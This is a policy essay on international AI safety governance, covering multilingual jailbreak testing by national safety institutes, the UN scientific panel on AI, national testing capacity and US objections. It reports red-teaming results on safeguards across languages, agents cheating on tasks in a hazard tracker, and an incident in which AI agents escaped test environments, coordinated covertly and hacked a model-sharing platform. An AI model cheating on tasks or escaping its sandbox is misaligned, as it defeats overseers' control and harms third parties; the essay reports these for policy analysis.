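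The United States has stayed in the network despite withdrawing its support from Bengio's report. Its institute hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025 and will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there, according to NIST (2026), the American standards agency. In 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on good practice, including how to choose benchmarks and make results comparable. France's institute published separate advice for evaluators who are short of money, staff or access. It suggests first identifying the decision a test would inform, then starting with a light assessment to see whether a deeper study is worthwhile.

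The network's members have also tested models together. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in early 2025 that checked whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore led the exercise, and institutes or government offices from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain took part.

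They tested two models, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral and Gemma 2 from Google. Anyone can download either model, so the institutes did not need a developer's permission. The English test set had 699 prompts on five kinds of harm:

- 251 jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its instructions;
- 148 prompts about private or sensitive information;
- 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime.

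Human translators and software translated these prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, though some languages received only part of the set. Native speakers checked the translations. Singapore then ran both models in all ten languages, while Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on slightly different computer set-ups. A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Human annotators from the participating institutes judged the same answers, and their verdict counted when the two disagreed.

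On average, the annotators found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, though Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. Safeguards in other languages were generally a little weaker than in English, with every language within about 10–15% of the English result. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of them acceptably. The choice of model mattered especially in Kiswahili, where the two differed by as much as 31 percentage points on a single kind of harm. Surprisingly, privacy safeguards were weaker in English than in other languages.

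The exercise also showed limits to how far a government could trust an AI model to grade answers. The AI judge and the human annotators disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Often the answer began with a warning and then gave harmful help. One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The AI judge accepted the reply because it contained a caution, but the human annotator thought its tone and detail encouraged the test. A regulator that relied on automatic grading could therefore think a product safer than it is.

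Vij and colleagues rightly call their findings indicative. The figures come from a single run in each language, and most languages had few annotators. Translation also caused problems. Canada's team, which judged the Cantonese answers in a Canadian context, found that some prompts no longer described any wrongdoing. For example, the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired in Canada in 2016. Neither model was among the most capable of its time. A Kenyan official can learn from the results that Kiswahili safeguards need checking in each model, but not how well the leading closed systems would do.

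A later exercise tested AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The main purpose was again to improve the testing methods, and the models' scores were secondary.

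### Research agendas and the NeurIPS proposal

Experts can also agree on what to study next. The Singapore Consensus came out of a conference that Singapore's government organised in May 2026, a year after the first. It has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include employees of AI companies, whereas companies review the International AI Safety Report from outside. These employees come from both builder states: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft for the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group for China.

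Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues argue that competitors can work together on research into managing AI's risks, because it often benefits everyone and gives away little of commercial value. The 2025 version of their report divided the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. The new version adds the resilience of society, because growing misuse has shown that prevention alone is not enough. It also gives more attention to open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The contributors estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it.

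The Consensus is a narrower kind of agreement than a risk assessment. Two rivals can both want better tests for cyberattacks while disagreeing about how likely a catastrophic attack is. Funders can use the Consensus to decide where to spend money, but a minister in Dhaka cannot use it to judge how worried to be.

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University goes further and proposes that the field's largest conference lead scientists in forming a consensus on questions that matter for policy. Researchers already produce plenty of evidence, he writes, and the International AI Safety Report is the best synthesis of it available, but there is no established process for forming a consensus about it. He doesn't want Bengio's team to take this on because their report already occupies more than a hundred people for months. He thinks the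 AI summits are too political, and cites the change between 2023, when the American vice-president spoke there about the full range of AI's risks, and 2025, when her successor said he had come to talk about opportunity.

NeurIPS has the advantage of size. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, and researchers submitted over 25,000 papers in 2025. Bommasani suggests starting with pilots that borrow from the IPCC, where authors reach agreement through discussion instead of voting and use standard terms for likelihood. Where authors still disagree, they should note the disagreement in the report.

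He admits that the conference has close ties to the AI industry, which supplies many of its attendees, some of its leadership and much of its money. He thinks conflict-of-interest rules like those for reviewing papers could manage this. That may be optimistic, because reassigning a paper can remove one reviewer's conflict, but it doesn't help when the whole conference depends on AI companies for funding.

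The deeper difficulty is Bommasani's definition of legitimacy. He considers a process legitimate if the participants are scientists and other scientists can easily join. For Cash and colleagues, legitimacy depends on whether the people who use an assessment see the process as fair. A process could satisfy every researcher at NeurIPS and still look to Ghana's government like a meeting of the AI industry. Bommasani wrote before the UN Panel took shape and mentions it only in a footnote, where he says its function was still unclear.

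### Who chooses the questions and the authors

Critics of expert-led assessment object that the countries with the most expertise decide what everyone else learns. The International AI Safety Report gives them some grounds for this objection. The 29 countries that nominated experts to it are largely the ones Britain invited to the Bletchley summit in 2023, which leaves 164 of the UN's 193 members without a nominee. Three African countries have nominees. None of the report's 33 writers lists an employer in Africa, Latin America or India. The chair, whom Britain had appointed, decided that the 2026 edition would concentrate on frontier risks.

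Several of these efforts also involve the same people. Bengio chairs this report, co-chairs the UN Panel and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the Consensus, also helped write the report, as did Bommasani. Such overlap is natural in a small field and not improper. But a government should treat agreement among these documents as weaker support than agreement among groups that worked separately.

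The best evidence for the objection comes from the joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each of the network's ten members did in its three published exercises. In all three, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's role grew over time. In the language exercise, its staff annotated Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis for that language. In the exercise on agents, they designed new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which are risks that matter in Kenya. But the published reports credit the lead institute with running those tasks, and the scoring used that institute's methods. Four members outside the lead contributed substantially to the design, and Kenya was the only one of them that did not run models.

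This division of work may have affected quality. In the exercise on agents, automatic scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The network has no Indian member to check the Telugu and Hindi scores, and Kenya had little control over how the scoring worked. Adan and colleagues do not claim that the division of work caused the unreliable scoring. They note that Canada, a rich country, also has no record of running models in any of the exercises, so poverty alone cannot explain Kenya's position. The documents don't show whether either country chose its role. Adan and colleagues propose giving every participant direct access to the models and the lead on at least one part of the work, with the right to publish.

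Defenders of the narrower approach reply that it produces reports sooner. Bengio's first team published an interim report within about six months, and his teams had added two full editions and two updates by the time the UN Panel first published. But most of this lead came from the time it took to set up the Panel, whose members wrote their first report in about four months. The gap should be smaller now that both bodies exist.

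An assessment body with a narrow subject and a chair who has the last word can also say more. Such a body can still be large. More than 100 people contributed to the 2026 edition, while the UN Panel has only 40 members. The chair can publish a conclusion that some advisers dispute and print their dissent beside it, whereas a panel of equals may have to soften the conclusion until everyone can accept it. A narrow subject also leaves room for detail, and the 2026 edition has separate sections on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. But neither body recommends policies, and the extra detail doesn't help a government whose main concern is a topic that Bengio's team dropped.

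The American withdrawal is the clearest argument for leaving the text to scientists. If the report had needed every government's agreement, the United States could have delayed it or bargained over the findings. Because it had no such power, its refusal in early 2026 meant only that its name was missing from a list, and the other governments received the full text on schedule.

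## The case for building each country's own capacity first

Suppose Malawi's health ministry wants to give midwives a chatbot that answers questions in Chichewa. Its officials could learn from the International AI Safety Report that models do worse in languages with little training data, but not whether this chatbot understands a woman going into labour. Some governments therefore argue that a country needs its own people who can test, adapt and question AI, and that no report can replace them.

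Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said on 23 November 2026 that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). She was speaking at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, which her government hosted with the UN. A Chinese-language Xinhua report, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), adds her remark that a state cannot protect its people if it cannot understand and regulate AI systems.

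### Testing AI and gaining access to it

Supporters of national capacity make two claims that are easily confused, though a state can accept either without the other. The safety claim is that a government cannot know whether an AI system works properly in its country unless somebody tests it under local conditions. The development claim is that poorer countries need computing power, data and skills to profit from AI and not just pay for it.

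At the General Assembly's briefing in June 2026, Uganda complained about missing scientific infrastructure for testing AI. Nepal's delegate said that algorithms were reaching the country's farmers, students, small businesses and local governments, yet Nepal continued to "inherit systems without international mechanisms to assess their standards", according to the automatic record from UN Transcripts. Kenya wanted regulators and the public to be confident that someone could test these systems. Its delegate said the risks of AI in healthcare may be very different from those in farming or banking, which is a reason to test each use separately.

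India and China talked mainly about development. India did not want the UN Panel to focus only on risks, and asked for equal attention to how developing countries could benefit from AI and to their shortages of infrastructure, data and skills. China, which can already test frontier AI, wanted capacity-building to be a core part of international cooperation and called for more open-source AI. It also has a commercial interest in this position, because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models and their reach would grow if more countries built on open systems.

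The South Centre, the developing countries' think tank, calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the global South in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It asks for technology transfer, more money for infrastructure and national control over training data. It also wants countries to have institutions that can test, evaluate and verify AI systems. Britain is closer to the South Centre's position on testing. It asked the Panel to concentrate on access to expertise, evaluation methods and shared tools "rather than infrastructure alone".

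The distinction affects how a government spends its money. A country could buy chips and open a data centre and still employ nobody who can evaluate a medical chatbot. Testers could keep a dangerous product out of hospitals without helping local AI companies. The two aims can also conflict, since a ministry that has promised to spread AI quickly has little reason to welcome a test that delays a launch.

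None of these governments rejects a shared scientific report. Uganda asked the Panel for independent assessments it could act on, and the South Centre wants the UN to remain the main forum for AI governance. They disagree with other supporters of the Panel about what deserves money and attention first.

### How the same model behaves in different languages

The best evidence that AI should be tested where people use it comes from research on language. A low-resource language has little machine-readable text for training and testing AI. Developers train their models largely on internet text, which underrepresents the languages of low- and middle-income countries, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026).

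The same news story, *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026), gives an example from medicine. The Gates Foundation had warned that when a pregnant woman in Malawi says her waters have broken, a model with poor language data could translate her words as "thrown away water". The foundation's illustration does not show how often such errors happen, but it does show why they are hard to notice from abroad. An English-speaking developer would see a harmless remark about water and miss the emergency that a midwife who spoke the woman's language would recognise.

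Many people could be exposed to errors like this. The UN Panel cites an estimate that one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness, and warns that fluent answers can hide mistakes. But it also reports that health workers in poorer settings already give better care with AI tools adapted to local languages. People can therefore fix poor performance in a language if they know about it.

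Safeguards also vary between languages, though less obviously. Researchers usually measure them by the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed, but several causes can affect that rate. A model may have weak safeguards in every language, or it may struggle to understand one language. Some harmful requests are harder to refuse than others, and a particular request may get past the safeguards in Bengali but not in English.

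*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) separated these causes with item response theory, a statistical method best known from exams. Examiners use it to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together, so that a low mark on a hard paper isn't mistaken for low ability. Here the AI models are the students and the harmful prompts are the questions. The method gives each model a score for general robustness, each prompt a score for difficulty and each language a score for how hard it is to process. A fourth score measures any extra weakness to a particular prompt in a particular language.

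The data consisted of 1.9 million responses in ten languages from 61 model configurations across five families of closed models, or about 3,100 responses for each configuration in each language. Of the 61 configurations, 22 (36%) were more vulnerable in English, although Koyejo had expected safeguards to be weakest in low-resource languages. Models also responded less consistently in low-resource languages, so a tester who tries each prompt only once could easily get a misleading result there.

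The extra weaknesses of particular prompts were concentrated in lower-resource languages and in requests about physical harm, such as theft and weapons. Overall translation quality explained little of this, though native speakers confirmed that a few severe mistranslations produced some of the most extreme results. Cultural differences may also have contributed.

These results fit the safety institutes' joint tests, where English was not always the safest language either. A Kenyan regulator cannot assume that a model with good English results is safe in Kiswahili, or that it is less safe than in English. This unpredictability is a stronger reason to test than a uniform decline in safety would be, because a regulator could allow for a uniform decline without testing.

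One of Koyejo's results is a reason not to run every test in every country. The statistical model's predictions scored 0.940 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When Koyejo left a language out of the data and predicted its results from the others, the score was still 0.875. A country could therefore learn much about its own language from tests in other languages. The predictions might be less reliable for a language with far less text than any of the ten languages in the data, and even predictions that are accurate on average would miss some of the individual failures that matter most to a hospital or a bank.

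The language research also does not show that every government has to run its own tests. Koyejo and the safety institutes found these differences by working across many languages at once, with native speakers checking the results. The case for a domestic testing team depends more on local knowledge and speed. Officials in Lilongwe know which products their clinics use and can test a new version when it arrives. They may also have patient records that they cannot lawfully send abroad.

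### The UN Panel's brief on capacity

In its second thematic brief, published on 22 November 2026, the day before the Bridgetown summit, the UN Panel describes three routes to AI capacity. A country can use existing systems, run or adapt openly available models, or build its own. The right choice depends on the problem, the resources available and national priorities, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026).

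The Panel pays particular attention to cheaper ways of building capacity. It considers the effect of frontier models on the productivity of whole economies still uncertain. Systems for specific tasks, by contrast, have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture, according to the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network (UNIN). The Panel also thinks that a country can adapt a language model at modest cost by combining an open model with rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. Of these, data can be reused most widely but currently attracts the least investment. A good collection of Chichewa medical questions, for instance, could help to train one model and test later ones.

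The Panel argues that countries following these routes, with guardrails on any frontier models they use, can avoid many of AI's risks while preparing to share in its benefits. This seems right for a narrow system that looks for disease in photographs of cassava leaves, because it cannot help anyone carry out a cyberattack. It is less convincing for open general-purpose models. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst in a tracker of AI agents' behaviour that appeared in early December 2026.

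Closed models also did badly on some measures in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). In tests of how often agents cheat on their tasks, for example, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. But a government that adapts an open model takes over part of the developer's job. It has to check that its changes have not weakened the safeguards, and it has no supplier to call when something goes wrong. So adapting an open model gives a country the most control but also increases its need for testers.

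The Panel notes that AI performs much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that people can bypass its safety protections more easily in some low-resource ones. It points to evaluation sets that countries develop with native speakers as a way to find such problems. An evaluation set is a collection of questions or tasks with a standard for judging the answers. Native speakers can base the questions and tasks on real local situations, which avoids some of the problems the safety institutes had with translated prompts.

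Secretary-General António Guterres used the brief in Bridgetown to argue that countries should test AI in their own languages. He said that models perform far worse and can be less safe in many of them, "from African languages to Caribbean creoles" (allAfrica, 2026). He added that more than 1,000 of these languages already have foundations to build on.

The Panel also warns that the usual measures of national capacity are incomplete. Governments can count chips, models and people who have finished a training course. But whether AI benefits a country also depends on relevant data, effective institutions and staff who can evaluate a system, all of which are much harder to measure. For example, a government could know that 10,000 civil servants had taken an AI course without knowing whether any of them could spot a bad medical translation.

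### What a small state would need

A small state can run a useful evaluation without copying Britain's AI Security Institute. Malawi could follow the French institute's advice and begin with one decision, such as whether to let midwives use a particular chatbot.

The ministry would need a few midwives to write realistic questions, Chichewa speakers to judge the answers and at least one person who understands test design. As a guide to the workload, the safety institutes' joint exercise produced 1,398 answers in English alone. At five minutes per answer, one person would need about 117 hours, or three working weeks, to judge them all. Having two people judge every answer would double that. The five minutes are a guess, and difficult medical answers could take longer, but most health ministries could manage a project of this size. The test designer would probably be the hardest person to find.

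Even a small country may have too many AI systems to test them all. Estonia, with fewer than 1.5 million people, told the General Assembly that it has more than 200 uses of AI in its public sector. If testing each one took one person three weeks, testing them all once would take that person well over a decade. Estonia publishes information about these systems, which helps its agencies share what they know and avoid duplication. Any government could start with a list like this, which takes little effort to make and helps officials decide which systems to test.

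**Computing power.** Testing a commercial chatbot requires very little hardware, because the chatbot runs on the developer's computers and the ministry pays for each use. With about 1,400 answers to judge, the ministry would spend most of the money on wages. An open model needs hardware, which the ministry could rent for the length of the test. Testing AI agents, which may work for hours on each task, costs much more, as does training or substantially altering a model.

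**Access to the model.** A basic language test requires only a model that is on sale, and all the models in Koyejo's study were closed. Developers decide whether to grant earlier or deeper access, and even Britain cannot count on getting it. A small state has more influence as a customer. Mottley argued in Bridgetown that governments should be able to cut off an AI model in an emergency and that this has to be "a condition of the sale". A purchasing contract could also require the supplier to allow tests and announce new versions. A large company might refuse such terms if only Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, asked for them.

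**Local data.** A few hundred well-chosen questions may be enough to test a text chatbot. Testing speech requires far more data because accents and dialects differ from one district to the next. In India, Google is funding Project Vaani to collect more than 150,000 hours of audio from every district in the country. A small state needs only a sample of such recordings to test a voice assistant, but the sample has to include the people the assistant is most likely to misunderstand. The state also has to keep some of the data private, since a developer could train a model on published test questions and make the results meaningless.

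These requirements suit some risks better than others. A team in Malawi has a clear advantage in testing Chichewa medical advice or scams that run through local mobile-money services, but almost none in testing whether a frontier model can break into a computer network. A model's hacking ability is much the same in Lilongwe as in London, and measuring it takes specialists, expensive simulations and often early access to the model. For such risks, a country that built its own team first would spend time and money learning what a better-equipped institute already knows.

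For testing to help, a country must also be able to act on the results. If Malawi's testers found that the chatbot missed one emergency in ten, the ministry would need the authority to delay it and a safer alternative to offer midwives.

### The UN network and the proposed fund

The UN has two main plans to help countries build capacity. Supporters launched one of them, the Global Network of Centres for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. According to dig.watch's summary of the launch session, *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*, speakers described how member countries were widening access to AI and sharing expertise, and encouraged others to join. Brazil told the General Assembly in June that it actively supports the network. Sharing expertise this way could spread good test methods quickly, but it does not in itself pay testers'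 salaries.

Guterres told the summit in India that the Global Fund on AI had a target of $3 billion for skills, data, affordable computing power and local AI industries. The South Centre backed the fund in July as a source of finance for infrastructure. The fund was still a proposal in late November, and Guterres, its most prominent advocate, leaves office at the end of December 2026.

If the fund reached its target and divided the money equally among the 134 members of the G77 and China, each country would get about $22 million. That would easily pay for a small evaluation team for years, but it would not buy much of a data centre. Evaluation would also compete with every other purpose of the fund. Because infrastructure is easy to show to voters and donors, a fund without a separate budget for evaluation could give countries more AI while barely improving their ability to evaluate it.

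Private donors have moved faster. The Gates Foundation committed $1 billion in September 2026 to AI projects in health, education and farming. It also brought together a coalition that aims to help more than three billion people use AI in their own language within five years. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) reports 60 initial signatories, including AI companies, researchers and governments. A secretariat will track each signatory's promises, though the coalition's members had not decided how to govern it when they announced it.

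Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation belong to the coalition. Their involvement makes it more likely that new language data will improve the products people use, but it does less for independent testing. A ministry that relied on the same companies for the model, the language data and the test questions would still be taking their word for the result. Governments could partly solve this by holding back some of the data for their own tests.

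### Separate national teams or shared ones

If every country built its own evaluation capacity, it would waste a lot of scarce skill. A team of ten in each of the UN's 193 member states would need 1,930 specialists, and most of them would test the same few models. The best testers could earn much more at an AI company, so a poor country might pay to train people and then lose them. Some countries also share a language. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda would gain little from writing three separate sets of general safety questions in Kiswahili.

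Many supporters of national capacity accept this and propose to share the work. Nepal asked for regional centres of excellence, joint research platforms and practical training. The 14 members of the Caribbean Community told the General Assembly about a plan for a regional AI hub for disaster preparation, which would coordinate data, simulations and training with nearby universities and the region's disaster agency. Caribbean governments could use a similar arrangement to test AI in the region's creoles. Participants in Bridgetown proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power.

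*Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, describes a Brazilian national AI plan that supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, and an African initiative that is developing models in African languages with prices in local currencies. Chatham House recommends that groups of countries agree on common evaluation methods, so that developers need not repeat costly certification in each market. It also takes up Costa Rica's suggestion that countries reach minimum compatibility by 2027, with shared terms, comparable risk categories and methods for testing in several languages. It warns that such groups could add to the fragmentation if they handle this badly, and that they cannot bind the United States or China.

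Countries can easily pool the chips, software and test-design expertise that evaluations require, because they all need roughly the same ones, but knowledge of each country's clinics, laws and frauds is harder to pool. A regional institute may also reproduce the inequality it is supposed to reduce if its richest member runs the tests and the others only supply translators. Kenya's limited part in the safety institutes' joint exercises suggests this could happen.

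The most practical arrangement is probably a regional institute with a small team in each country. Five people in Barbados could not keep up with every frontier model, but they could tell a Caribbean institute which products the island's hospitals and banks use and add their own cases to its tests. They could also explain the results to a minister deciding whether to switch a system off.

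## The case against a United Nations assessment of AI

The United States, the largest builder state, does not want a scientific panel at the UN, though governments that put national capacity first still do. On 12 February 2026 its representative asked the General Assembly for a recorded vote on the 40 people the Secretary-General had proposed for the UN Panel. She called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 member states did not vote.

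### The American objection

The US representative, Lauren Lovelace, said she spoke "with sovereignty in mind". She wanted the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to leave alone technologies that "will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". According to AP (2026), she also said the United States would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and would work with "like-minded nations" instead. She complained, too, of the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members.

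The UN's account of the meeting records no explanation from Paraguay. Ukraine supports the Panel, and its abstention had little to do with the American argument. Its delegate objected to one member, the Russian AI regulation expert Andrei Neznamov, over what he called close links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank.

Six months earlier, on 26 August 2025, the Assembly had adopted the founding resolution by consensus, and nobody had asked for a vote. At the same meeting, the American delegate demanded a vote on cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and cast the only vote against it, as the United Nations recorded. American policy also predated February, since the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already opposed international bodies creating frameworks for AI governance, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value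 coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). One change by February was that the Panel had members, and Lovelace objected to it "as currently constituted".

Later statements were broader. Five months before the Global Dialogue's first session, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told governments that "we totally reject global governance of AI" and accused the Dialogue of keeping up an "atmosphere of fear" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The consultations for that session drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

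The United States still sent representatives to Geneva in July, though only at working level. Katie Strickland, an adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke there about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. In September President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*).

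These statements conflate three claims: that the UN has no authority over AI, that it lacks the ability to assess AI, and that a shared assessment would lead to regulation.

### Whether the UN has the authority

Article 13 of the UN Charter tells the General Assembly to "initiate studies and make recommendations" that promote international cooperation, including on economic and social matters. A panel that reviews published research and is not allowed to make recommendations is well within this mandate. It cannot force a government or company to hand over data, and no state has to act on its findings.

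The United States also led the Assembly's March 2024 resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which had more than 120 co-sponsors (Mills 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). President Biden was in office then, and a new administration can change American policy. But the Charter has not changed since, and it would be odd if it allowed the Assembly to call for trustworthy AI but not to ask scientists about the research on it.

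Lovelace's list of proper UN business also covers some of the Panel's subjects. It includes human rights, which one of the Panel's working groups studies, and international security. On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that the subject belonged there because AI makes it easier to get expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons. Kratsios took part but warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

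The argument about authority is stronger against the Global Dialogue, which is explicitly about governance. But the Dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot bind anyone.

### Whether the UN is able to do it

In diplomatic English, "competence" usually means legal authority, so Lovelace may not have been questioning anyone's ability. Ability still matters, because a poor UN assessment could mislead the governments that depend on it most.

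The Panel's members write its reports, not UN officials, so the quality of the reports depends on the members. The two Americans are Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota, who works on AI, data mining and high-performance computing, and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado who studies how computers can represent the meaning of words. Neither works for a frontier developer. But four members have their main job at large American technology companies, writes Tony Oweke, the former negotiator, for the Council on Foreign Relations. Since both Americans are academics, those four must hold other nationalities. The cap of two members per country has therefore still let in people who know the American industry from the inside, along with conflicts of interest. Oweke notes that some of these companies face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own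 staff.

The Panel's first thematic brief, published in September 2026, described how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It warned of a slight but real chance of catastrophic and irreversible harm. The brief suggests that the Panel has some understanding of frontier AI, but the Panel could write it only after others had investigated the incident.

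Lovelace's complaint about selection has some merit. Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that two UN agencies and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates. The criteria were public. But the Assembly received one list of 40 names for 40 seats, so a government that objected to one candidate could only accept the whole list, oppose it, or abstain, as Ukraine did.

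Lovelace's fear of authoritarian influence is harder to reconcile with how the Panel works. Russia and China can nominate experts, and Ukraine's complaint shows why some governments worry about whom they nominate, but neither country can change the report's text. The richer states that kept a plenary of governments out of the Panel's design were already guarding against such influence.

### Whether an assessment would lead to regulation

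The fear of regulation is the most plausible part of the American case. The Panel makes no recommendations, but in its resolution the UN General Assembly also told the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, due in May 2027, to hold talks among governments. The talks are meant to reach "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact.

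Politicians can also use the Panel's findings however they like. The day after the September brief came out, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing of AI" and a multilateral framework for managing its risks. Climate science has already led to treaties. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, governments agreed on the UN climate convention in 1992, and the Kyoto Protocol followed in 1997.

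The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it, so its emission targets never bound the country. A scientific report has even less power over an unwilling state. It could persuade other governments to regulate, and American companies would have to follow those rules when selling there. That is a real commercial risk, but leaving the UN Panel would not remove it. The risk categories of the International AI Safety Report, which is not a UN document, already appear in Chinese AI law, according to participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise. Governments can also regulate without a shared assessment, and their rules may be worse as a result.

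Both sides can cite a vote held in late November 2026. Russia had introduced a draft resolution on AI governance that affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together and addressed support for the Panel and the Dialogue. A General Assembly committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the co-sponsors included Belarus and North Korea and that the Assembly was due to consider the draft in December. People who fear that authoritarian governments will try to steer UN work on AI can cite this draft as evidence.

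Yet many of the Panel's supporters resisted the text too. Switzerland, Norway and Japan voted against. Britain said the text lacked consensus, and the European Union said it was an attempt to influence the review of the UN's digital policy before governments had properly discussed it. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue. A government can evidently support a scientific panel and still oppose a political text that mentions it. There is also little agreement to build on, and a global regulator is a long way off if 193 states cannot agree on who should discuss AI.

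### Whether climate science is the right model

Trump made his own comparison with climate change in September, when he said that the people now warning about AI were "the very same people" who had predicted that everyone would be dead from global warming in 12 years. Borenstein traced the figure to a 2018 UN report, which said that the world was about 12 years from passing 1.5°C of warming but did not predict that everyone would die.

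A better reason to doubt the comparison with climate science is that AI researchers have no theory like the physics climate scientists rely on. That physics has not changed since 1896, when Svante Arrhenius estimated how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet. AI researchers can predict fairly well how a language model's errors in predicting text will fall as its developer adds data and computing power, but they are much worse at predicting which abilities will appear or what people will do with them. Companies also own much of the best evidence about AI, while climate measurements are mostly public.

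AI also changes while experts are writing about it. A developer may fix a weakness, or release a new model with different weaknesses, a week after a report describes it, whereas carbon dioxide behaves the same whatever the IPCC writes. Oweke points out that the IPCC's long cycles also allow more extensive review than an annual report can receive.

The best reply is that the IPCC did not start with settled answers either. In its 1990 report, it said that scientists were unlikely to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally for a decade or more. Governments still found it useful to know what scientists agreed on and where they were guessing. The UN Panel also avoids government approval, the slowest part of the IPCC's method.

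Private data is a harder problem, though there is a precedent for obtaining some of it. Technical panels under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, included experts from companies that made or used the harmful chemicals. Some of those companies could profit by selling substitutes, but an AI developer has no such reason to publish its worst test results.

How much this delay matters depends on the subject. Effects on employment or schooling usually take years to unfold, governments hold some of the data, and economists have established ways of studying them, so an annual review can be useful there. But an annual review of whether the newest model can break into a bank will nearly always describe an older model. Governments therefore have good reason to expect less from the Panel on frontier capabilities, but the delay is a weak argument for having no panel, particularly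 for a government whose main worries are jobs and schools.

### Talks between the United States and China

Countries that reject a UN role still face AI dangers that cross borders, and American officials accept this up to a point. In June 2026, a State Department official said the United States opposed global AI standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov. The obvious partner is China, the only other country with many frontier developers.

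In September, after a summit with China, the United States announced a dialogue between the two countries on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

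Bilateral talks have advantages. The two governments have authority over most of the important AI companies, can exchange secrets and can discuss the military uses that the UN Panel has to leave out. Two countries can also agree faster than 193. Other countries may benefit without taking part, much as states without nuclear weapons benefited from American and Soviet arms treaties.

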